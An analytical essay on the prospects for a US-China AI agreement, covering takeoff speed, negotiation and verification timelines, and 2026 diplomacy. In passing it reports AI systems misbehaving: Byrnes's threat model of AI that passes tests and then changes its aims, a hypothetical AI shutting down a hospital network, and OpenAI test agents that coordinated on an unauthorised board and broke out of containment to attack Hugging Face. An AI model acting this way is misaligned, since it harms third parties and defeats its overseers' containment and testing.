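Other people think takeoff speed matters little because the main obstacle would be the same at any speed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, put the chance that a treaty would actually limit the most advanced AI work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero". Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Their estimate is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It appears in the middle section of the article.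 According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model, wrote most of that section after a conversation with one of them. They edited the section, and the rest of the article supports the same conclusion.

They argue that the United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They also think China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from a treaty that slowed everyone else while it tried to speed up. Inspectors would struggle to catch it, because the same AI can draft a legal brief or help design a protein, with no difference visible from outside. Detecting a violation might not help either. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but lacked the political will to enforce it.

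None of these reasons is about how fast AI improves. If they are right, P(agreement | fast) and P(agreement | slow) are both close to zero. Even if one were ten times the other, for example 1 percent under a slow takeoff and 0.1 percent under a fast one, an effective treaty would be very unlikely in both cases.

They consider an effective treaty almost impossible, but they also think China strongly favours international arms control for AI and would take part if it expected an advantage. So a treaty might quite likely be available whenever Washington wanted one, even if China never complied with it. A forecasting question that resolves when governments sign would therefore get a very different answer from one that resolves when they comply.

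"Essentially zero" also seems too confident. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China access to cloud services and advanced chips, including chips already in circulation. That would require much the same tracking that they consider impractical under a treaty. Their examples of smuggling show how hard such tracking is, but a treaty could at least give inspectors permission to enter Chinese data centres. If inspectors can detect cheating, but only slowly, takeoff speed matters again, because a breach of the same length gives the cheater a bigger advantage when AI is improving faster.

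### Unlikely agreements and undesirable ones

Dodge and Hochberg make a separate claim that an AI treaty would be bad for the United States. People often combine this with the claim that a treaty is unlikely, but either could be true without the other.

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street published a week before a summit between Trump and Xi, is mainly about whether an agreement would be desirable. It supports talks, voluntary norms and channels for managing crises, but advises the United States not to sign enforceable limits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the construction of battleships and appeared to work for about a decade. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, the other countries had spent years designing their navies around the limits. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the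 Soviet Union signed before immediately starting a huge secret weapons programme. R Street thinks an AI treaty would have both problems, since AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage for inspectors to measure.

These are reasons to doubt that a treaty would be worth having, but not that governments would sign one, since in both cases they did. R Street's warning that talks might drift into binding limits would make little sense if such limits were impossible. Someone who finds the argument convincing should lower their forecast only as far as they expect it to convince American officials. Their forecast for an incident channel should hardly fall, since R Street favours one.

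### Accidents without coordination

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a slow takeoff in which governments have years of warning and still fail to coordinate. In *My AGI Threat Model*, from March 2021, he imagined AI that makes long-term plans and keeps learning after release, so its aims may come to differ from those its designers intended. He expected this to cause "a series of increasingly-worse accidents" over some number of years, ending in an irreversible catastrophe.

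He thought people would fail to prevent it for three connected reasons. More and more groups would be able to build such AI, and they would be hard to monitor because researchers publish their ideas and billions of graphics chips already exist. Nobody could prove that a safe version was impossible, and there would always be another plausible way to attempt one. There would also be no easy, low-risk way to find out whether an attempt had worked, since an AI that behaved well in a test could change its aims as it kept learning.

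Suppose a company's AI shuts down a hospital network, and the company announces that it has changed its training method. Critics suspect the new method will fail too, but they can't prove it, and a realistic trial would be dangerous. Other companies say their own systems never had the fault. A government might reasonably conclude that a ban would be an overreaction to a problem engineers were about to fix, and it could reach the same conclusion after each later accident.

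Byrnes chose a slow takeoff to show that things could go badly even then, and wrote that a fast one would be "even worse". But his argument limits how much speed can matter. Someone who accepted it might put P(agreement | slow) at 5 percent, though Byrnes gave no such figure himself. If they also thought that a fast takeoff would not make agreement any more likely, P(agreement | fast) could be at most 5 percentage points lower.

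The claim about monitoring is the easiest to question. Most of the world's graphics chips are in ordinary computers, but Scher and colleagues point out that training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments might be able to track. This could change if algorithms keep improving as quickly as they have, cutting the number of chips needed to a third each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would then need only about 40 after five years (10,000 ÷ 3^5). A longer takeoff would then make monitoring harder, which is another way slow progress could work against agreement.

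Governments can also ban a technology without knowing how to fix it. Byrnes's argument shows why they might never agree on a safety standard, but they could still agree on a moratorium if the accidents frightened them enough.

### Agreement before takeoff

Scher and colleagues give a different reason to pay less attention to takeoff speed. They think the agreement has to come before takeoff. Their proposal would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, the point from which many forecasters measure takeoff. The United States and China would lead a coalition to locate advanced chips, move large groups of them into monitored sites and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

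They argue that waiting would make all of this harder. An agreement to prevent dangerous AI from being built can focus on training. Once such an AI exists, governments also have to control everyone who can run a copy, which would require much more intrusive inspections. An AI that could do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, making limits on chips less effective. Meanwhile, more chips would spread around the world, and some governments might build secret data centres.

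If that is right, the forecast depends mainly on politics before takeoff, when nobody knows how fast it will be. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expected this to change if leaders came to understand the risks. Until then, they recommended starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding stricter limits as political support grew.

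This view can be written as a formula. Let *b* be the chance of an agreement before takeoff, and *d* the chance of one during takeoff if there was none before. Then

P(agreement | speed) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *d*

Only *d* has to depend on speed. The numbers below are invented, and *b* is 20 percent throughout.

| Chance of a late agreement (*d*) | P(agreement, slow takeoff) | P(agreement, fast takeoff) |
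|---|---|---|
| 5% if slow, 1% if fast | 24% | 21% |
| 40% if slow, 5% if fast | 52% | 24% |

Two people with the same view of politics today could still disagree about how much takeoff speed matters. Someone who thinks late agreements are nearly impossible will see little difference between slow and fast takeoff, while someone who expects governments to negotiate during takeoff may see a large one.

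The chance of an early agreement might also depend on speed, because leaders act on their expectations. A president who expects a fast takeoff has more reason to sign an agreement before it starts. If such expectations are at all accurate, *b* will be somewhat higher in futures where takeoff would be fast, which would reduce or even reverse the advantage of slow takeoff.

An early agreement could also set the speed of takeoff, as the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would. One reader of *Short timelines* objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A strong enough treaty might still stretch a fast takeoff over many years, but governments would have to keep it in force the whole time, even though the technology would allow a much faster takeoff.

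The claim that an agreement must come before takeoff is about which agreements would work, but governments may still sign one too late. A forecast of whether there will be any treaty should include late ones, so takeoff speed may matter a lot to it. Speed matters less if the forecast counts only agreements that would prevent superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues are right that those need an early start.

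## Whether an agreement could be reached and verified in time

Governments probably won't negotiate strict limits on AI until their leaders are seriously worried about its risks. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, introduced the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. The window for an agreement runs from that moment to the point of no return, after which an agreement could no longer meaningfully reduce the risk. An agreement comes in time if governments can negotiate it and start verifying compliance before the window closes.

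A fast takeoff tends to shorten the window, but a slow takeoff can leave less time if leaders become alarmed late. Suppose the point of no return comes at the end of the takeoff. Leaders who become alarmed three years before the start of a six-month takeoff have three and a half years, while leaders who become alarmed five years into a six-year takeoff have one. Guest's term fits both cases because it doesn't assume that a particular incident causes the alarm. A speech by an influential figure might be enough to cause it.

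### Guest's estimate

Guest imagined an agreement between the United States and China to ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous aims. Officials would identify these runs by rough signs such as their size. Both countries would accept inspections and monitoring hardware in their chips, and help keep chips from countries that hadn't joined. On the ladder used here, this is an agreement to limit training.

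His forecast assumes that policy elites and the general public in both countries have already had a risk awareness moment. It also assumes that advocates push hard, with at least ten people working on it full time, in a field that then had about 100. Under those conditions he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what to ask of China. If they did, he gave a 70 percent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow:

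P(serious negotiations | awareness and push) = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

He rounded this to 40 percent. By "serious" he meant talks that would end in an agreement unless a catastrophe or the point of no return came first. So the 40 percent is roughly the chance that the two countries would reach an agreement if they had unlimited time. To get an overall forecast, one would still have to multiply it by the chance that the risk awareness moments happen and the chance that the talks finish in time.

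Guest's main reason for optimism at the first step was that he was already assuming wide acceptance that the risks are high. His reasons for doubt were distrust of China, the loss of useful training runs and the intrusiveness of inspections. By the second step many of the obstacles are gone, and he worried mostly that the two sides would fail to agree on terms, for example over verification.

He looked for data on how often proposed agreements between countries succeed, and was more than 90 percent confident that nobody had published a good dataset. The 60 and 70 percent figures are therefore his own judgement. The result would be 30 percent if both were ten points lower and 56 percent if both were ten points higher.

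Guest was about 70 percent confident that if American policy elites had a risk awareness moment, their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year. He also thought that alarm in one country might be enough for an agreement, because that country could compensate the other for joining.

### How long the talks would take

Guest had better evidence on how long negotiations take. He used five reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to give a starting estimate, and weighted each class by how relevant he thought it was.

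| Reference class | Weight | Mean duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

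The weighted average is about four and a half years:

0.10 × 3.4 + 0.20 × 3.9 + 0.20 × 9.4 + 0.20 × 2.9 + 0.30 × 3.2 = 4.54

The safeguards agreements raise the average considerably, since the other four classes average only 3.3 years. These agreements let international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't building any. Guest counted from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its safeguards agreement came into force. Some of those countries may have seen little reason to hurry, which makes them a poor guide to how quickly a frightened United States and China would act. But this is the only class made up entirely of inspection agreements, and inspections may be the slowest part of an AI agreement too.

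The classes also overlap, so the five averages provide less evidence than they would if the classes were separate. The SALT I treaty is in both of the first two classes, and the last class is a subset of the one above it. The averages exclude any progress made before formal talks and any negotiations that failed. Excluding failures matters less here, because Guest's "serious negotiations" are by definition ones that would succeed given time.

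He then adjusted the average for how AI seemed different. The main adjustment was for fear, which would make leaders hurry more than in the past, although they might also stall while learning which safety measures worked best. He made a medium adjustment for technology that could speed up the talks, such as language models that find acceptable compromises, and a small one for preparatory work by advocates. He also made two small adjustments in the other direction, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his reference classes and because international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

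Guest's final estimate was four years from the risk awareness moments to a signed agreement, with a 90 percent chance that it would take between two and eight years. Most of his reference classes start instead at formal talks or a written proposal, but he expected this to make a difference of only months. Although he emphasized fear, his estimate was only about half a year below the historical average.

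### The Bristol follow-up

Guest left open whether the window would be long enough. Later in 2023, a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated that there was "at least" a 40 percent chance of having enough time to implement his agreement.

The Bristol figure is also 40 percent, but it is the chance that there would be time, while Guest's is the chance that governments would negotiate seriously. Multiplying them gives 16 percent, which neither author proposed. The calculation assumes that Guest's conditions hold and that the two chances are independent.

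The Bristol author thought there was a 44 percent chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment. For China, the report gives 57 percent in one place and 54 percent in another. If neither had happened yet, the author gave a 60 percent chance of one by 2026. The author expected inspections to be fully working six to twelve months after an agreement came into force, or one to three months after with good preparation.

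The estimate depends mostly on timelines. The author relied on a review of forecasts with a median date of 2045 for transformative AI, defined as AI that would more than double the world economy within four years, and was sceptical that it would come much sooner. People with shorter timelines should expect less time. If a risk awareness moment came at the end of 2026, Guest's four years and another year for inspections would last until the end of 2031. That is more than three years after the median date Kokotajlo gave in April 2026 for the full automation of software engineering, although the point of no return might come well after that milestone.

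The author first guessed that negotiations would take only one or two years after a risk awareness moment, especially if governments agreed on the principle first and settled the details later. The report instead used Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research. Whether one or two years is realistic matters a great deal.

### The chance of finishing in time

The following calculation is illustrative and isn't Guest's own. It assumes that the length of the talks follows a lognormal distribution, in which talks are as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice it. Guest had roughly this shape in mind. If *w* is the window in years and *m* is the median length of the talks, then

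P(agreement in time) = 0.40 × Φ(ln(*w*/*m*) / 0.42)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 0.42 is the spread that produces Guest's range of two to eight years. For a two-year window, ln(2/4)/0.42 is about −1.65. Five percent of the curve lies below that value, and 40 percent of 5 percent is 2 percent. The last column uses the same spread but a median of 1.5 years, the middle of the Bristol author's first guess.

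| Window | Talks take 4 years (median) | Talks take 1.5 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Almost 0% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 7% |
| 2 years | 2% | 30% |
| 4 years | 20% | 40% |
| 8 years | 38% | 40% |

On Guest's estimate, an agreement is very unlikely unless the window lasts several years. On the quicker estimate, a two-year window gives a good chance of agreement, and extending it beyond four years adds almost nothing. Two people who both expect a two-year window could therefore put the chance at 2 percent and 30 percent while disagreeing only about diplomacy. With a six-month window, the chance is close to zero on both estimates.

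The smallest numbers are too precise to take literally. A one-year window gives 0.02 percent because the lognormal curve makes very quick talks very rare, but nobody knows whether the curve is right. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance that frightened governments would finish within a year would get 2 percent (5 percent of 40 percent), which is a hundred times higher.

People who are unsure how long the window will be should average the probabilities for each possible length, rather than use the average length. Under Guest's estimate, an even chance of a one-year or eight-year window gives about 19 percent, while the average window of four and a half years would give 24 percent.

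### Whether urgency would shorten the talks

The calculation's most serious omission is that the length of the talks may depend on how much time is available. Leaders who believe they have 18 months won't plan for four years of talks. Governments can move quickly when they are frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

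If urgency always cut the median length of the talks to half the window, the chance of an agreement in time would be 38 percent for a window of any length, and takeoff speed would not affect the forecast. This is an extreme case, and it can't hold for very short windows because lawyers and inspectors need some minimum time. But it shows that the case for slow takeoff depends on how far governments can shorten the process.

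Leaders can also hurry only if they know the window is short, and no one will announce the point of no return in advance. A government that wrongly thinks it has ten years will negotiate at the usual speed. Urgency may lower the 40 percent if it sets off the kind of dash that MIRI fears. But the two sides could also agree on a temporary freeze while they negotiate, which would lengthen the window.

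Guest thought there was at least a 40 percent chance that his agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty, which could save time on ratification. He also thought that, once the two countries had signed, there was a 70 percent chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or they would be mostly following it informally.

The US-China talks of 2026 suggest that some delays have little to do with motivation. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, expected the new AI dialogue to take at least one to two years and to end in a flexible mix of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures rather than an arms control treaty. That is as long as the Bristol author first allowed for strict limits on training, though Asia Society was not assuming a risk awareness moment.

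According to Asia Society, few officials have both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary arrangements with companies, but it has no power over their release. China has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced AI. Earlier talks between the two countries began in Geneva in May 2024 but ended after the change of administration in Washington, which Asia Society attributes mainly to staffing by generalists. A frightened president could give an agency more power in a day, but training enough people to use it would take longer.

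### How long verification takes to build

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long it would take to prepare ways of checking whether a country is obeying an AI agreement. They assumed worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

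| Method | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit declared data centres, count chips and install cameras | Could start at once |
| A regulator keeps a register of who owns AI chips and where they are | Under 1 year |
| Software recognises permitted work from chips' power use and data traffic | Under 2 years |
| Engineers add a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips | 1–3 years |
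| Manufacturers replace existing chips with more secure ones | 2–5 years |
| Manufacturers develop chips that can run AI but can't practically train it | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

The quick methods need more access. An inspector can count chips today, but only if a government lets foreigners into its data centres. To train the software in the third row, inspectors would need to see the code on some machines for a while to learn what permitted work looks like. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors might have to live on site, with limits on their contact with home, to stop them leaking secrets. The secure processors would allow checks that expose less, since they could record what a chip was doing and the case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

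Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about devices outside the AI chip, which they think might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. One of their proposals would work roughly as follows:

1. Both countries inspect a device and install it in the network of a data centre.
2. The device turns the data passing through into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that doesn't reveal the data but would expose any later change to it.
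3. The country under inspection takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, and test whether the work broke the rules.
5. The other country learns the result without seeing the data.

The devices are only part of this system. The neutral data centre would need hardware that both countries trusted, and Scher and Thiergart think agreeing on it could take years of collaboration. Harack and colleagues themselves expect a robust system to take a few years if the main governments make a serious effort. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, still recommends a fully verifiable data centre and government research programmes on verification.

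*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature. It cites the longest estimate, 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to require the same hardware everywhere.

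Much of the gap between this estimate and Scher and Thiergart's two to five years comes from how quickly new chips replace old ones. Gan's model of a pause assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, chips made from now on would provide three quarters of the world's computing power after one year, and more than 99 percent after four. But the old chips would still exist, with as much total computing power as the world has today. If a cheater needs only a few thousand of them, even 99 percent coverage may be too little, and inspectors would have to find the old chips and either modify them or shut them down.

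If a fast takeoff left governments only months, they would have to rely on methods that were already in place or needed almost no preparation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three depend mainly on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies) and could give some assurance fairly quickly. Violators could probably evade the layers that use secure chips, network devices and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues are also unsure how well the human layers would work, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

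Urgency could persuade governments to open their data centres, but it would do less to speed up chip manufacturing. For illustration, if inspections take a year to set up and nobody starts until the agreement is signed, a four-year window leaves three years for talks. That lowers the chance of finishing in time from 20 to 10 percent under Guest's estimate, but only from 40 to 38 percent under the quicker estimate. If the setup work starts alongside the talks and finishes before they do, neither chance falls.

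Governments could begin even earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on whether exported chips are where they should be, partly because these would also test methods for later AI agreements. One check measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers. A quick reply means the chip must be close to the server, since no signal travels faster than light. The United States could want this for its export controls even if it didn't expect to sign a treaty with China.

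### Which agreements need little verification

The less demanding levels of agreement avoid most of these delays. Harack and colleagues rate an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks as verifiable today, provided the country sharing it can accept the risk of misuse. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

An incident channel needs hardly any verification, because if one country stays silent about an accident, the other is little worse off than it would be without the channel. But an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies could require each side to know what is happening on the other's computers. Harack and colleagues think this isn't verifiable now but might be after five years.

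Sharing test methods is also easy. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. Stronger shared testing, in which both countries run agreed tests, is harder to verify. Each side would need to know that the model it tested was the one the other was using, and that nobody had stolen the model during the test. Scher and Thiergart expected basic tools for this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a capable state.

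Transparency about training could start quickly at declared sites, but undeclared ones are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, but smaller ones are easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of enforcement methods, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of facility that monitors could detect (the H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip), but acknowledges that the figure rests on a single analysis. Because hidden sites may be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards.

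Limits on training are harder still to verify, because inspectors also have to show that the chips they can see aren't doing something forbidden. Scher and colleagues propose moving the chips into monitored sites, which they think is for now the only feasible way to do this short of destroying them. The process could easily take months or years, since there are already millions of AI chips and no central record of them.

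A moratorium requires the most political will, but a crude one might be easier to verify than a limit. If chips are switched off, an inspector doesn't need to know what they were computing. A pause that lets companies keep serving customers, as Plan A does, lacks this advantage because inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from secret training.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) doubts that AI verification can match its nuclear counterpart. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty banning "dangerous" AI, but a weaker one to a treaty limiting the number of operations in a training run, because counting operations is more like counting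 missiles. Such a limit would still restrict some harmless projects and miss some small, dangerous ones.

All these lead times assume that governments and companies cooperate. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that laws, commercial interests and concerns about sovereignty may become obstacles before the technology does. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can reveal a breach of Plan A but can't give either country a reason to stay in it as the balance of power changes. He is right, but good monitoring removes one reason to leave, the fear that the other side is cheating. His objection is also more about how long an agreement would last than whether governments would sign one.

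### Keeping up after the agreement begins

Verification that is good enough at the start of a pause in AI development may not stay good enough. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In his model, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it.

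As that time shrinks, inspections have to be more thorough and more frequent, which costs more. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive to be worthwhile for both countries after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not work even at the start. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

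The inputs are illustrative, so the exact months mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. It also implies that more closely matched countries need more monitoring. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A slow takeoff gives diplomats more time, but it also gives the weaker country more time to build data centres, which could make that country harder to deter.

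Governments could gain time by limiting the production of new chips during the pause. Inspectors would then have to monitor chip factories as well as data centres. The factories may be easier to monitor because there are so few of them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips.

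## Whether alarming incidents lead governments to agree

People who expect warning shots to produce agreement often cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes this comparison in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article written before Trump and Xi met in May 2026. He writes that nuclear negotiations "produced zero substantive results" until the crisis. Within about nine months, the two countries had signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

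### What the missile crisis changed

The test-ban talks were further along by 1962 than this account suggests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations in Geneva in October 1958, after years of public alarm about fallout. All three stopped testing that autumn without signing anything, and the pause lasted almost three years. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Soviet Union rejected an American and British proposal to ban all tests except those underground. A year later it signed a treaty with much the same terms. "Zero" is also an exaggeration, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

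The crisis seems to have persuaded leaders to accept a deal that diplomats had already worked out. Leaders still didn't settle the hardest question, how many inspections a year each country would allow at the sites of suspicious underground tremors, so the treaty left out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. An AI incident might similarly help governments finish an agreement that already exists in draft and accept the parts that need no inspectors.

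Other crises had no such effect. In 1961 the same two countries confronted each other over Berlin, and the Soviet Union ended the pause in nuclear testing during that crisis. Anyone who studies only the crises that came before treaties will overestimate how often crises lead to them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a post from May 2026, for example, lists only shocks that led to new rules, including the nuclear tests of the 1950s, the Chernobyl disaster and Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance.

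Chernobyl is probably the best precedent for an alarming incident leading governments to agree. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, though it didn't require them to close any reactors.

McGuire doubts that China would respond as the superpowers did in 1963, partly because he thinks its leaders have never been through a comparable crisis. But in 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders feared a nuclear attack and left Beijing. The two governments opened border talks but signed no arms control agreement. So even if McGuire is wrong that China's leaders lack this experience, he may be right about how China would respond.

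### Talks without an incident

The United States and China began to discuss AI without any such scare. They recognised the need for official talks in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), which calls the outcomes "modest". McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about limits on chip exports. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while the United States saw them as a way to manage specific risks.

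Later in 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this sensible but expects nuclear weapons to be "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in its armed forces.

So the two governments could reach at least one undemanding understanding without an AI incident. The events of 2026 would have to show more than that to support the warning-shot claim.

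### Mythos and the May summit

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments stopped official talks on AI safety and argued mainly about chips. This changed after the American company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software and could apparently write working attacks on them quickly. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners and researchers because most of the flaws it had found were still open to attack.

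According to Geopolitechs, a US Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes an American official who wanted to use the visit to open a channel of communication about AI. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks.

Officials were reacting to what Mythos could do, not to any disaster it had caused. They mainly feared that terrorists or criminals would get hold of something similar. The two governments can cooperate against that threat relatively easily, because neither wants terrorists to have such a tool. The episode is weaker evidence about whether they would cooperate against an AI that had escaped human control.

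Competition with China also contributed to the alarm. Geopolitechs cites estimates that Chinese models were about seven or eight months behind the best American ones. If Washington reviewed American models before release, Chinese companies would catch up faster unless Beijing did the same. If Washington restricted access to American models and Beijing didn't restrict access to Chinese ones, terrorists could use a Chinese equivalent. Mythos was therefore evidence of danger and also a reason for Washington to seek rules that would bind China.

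### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This was much closer to the usual idea of a warning shot than Mythos was, because AI systems had attacked a real company during a test that was supposed to be contained.

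The breach can't have caused the September AI talks, because the governments were already planning them. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the breach. By 22 July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report of the plans, which followed from the decision in May. Most of the agenda also predated the breach. Geopolitechs describes a newspaper report from early May that the talks could cover AI models that behave unexpectedly.

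The breach may still have made the talks more urgent. Shortly before them, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wrote that "recent rogue AI incidents" made the timing critical, although it told readers not to expect a treaty. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also pointed to the growing number of incidents. Xiao found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks.

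But both were outside government and favoured talks, so their reaction is weak evidence of how officials responded. It would be stronger evidence if the September agreement had gone further than officials had in mind before July. One consultant quoted by the Washington Examiner expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. An incident channel goes further than that, but at least one American official had wanted one since May.

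### The September agreement

China and the US held their first AI talks during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round dealt with tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

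The White House then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. It now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the Super Intelligence Dialogue isn't limited to systems more capable than people. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

China's account of the meeting said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Four days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI globally (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing apparently didn't want an arrangement between two powers to replace a wider one.

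Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and share ways of keeping human judgement in command of AI. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. These plans would not require either country to develop AI more slowly.

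### The Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the meeting, Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

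In a television interview the next day, Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The American broadcaster VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has said publicly how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

The leaders were willing to put other commitments in writing. During the same visit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

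At face value, the understanding goes beyond the one from 2024 and contradicts McGuire's prediction that nuclear weapons would be the only case of its kind. But Bessent's version applies to "major military actions", and without a text each government can decide for itself what counts as major.

Trump's position seemed to change that week. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November, back in Washington, he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), Trump also told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes",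 but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

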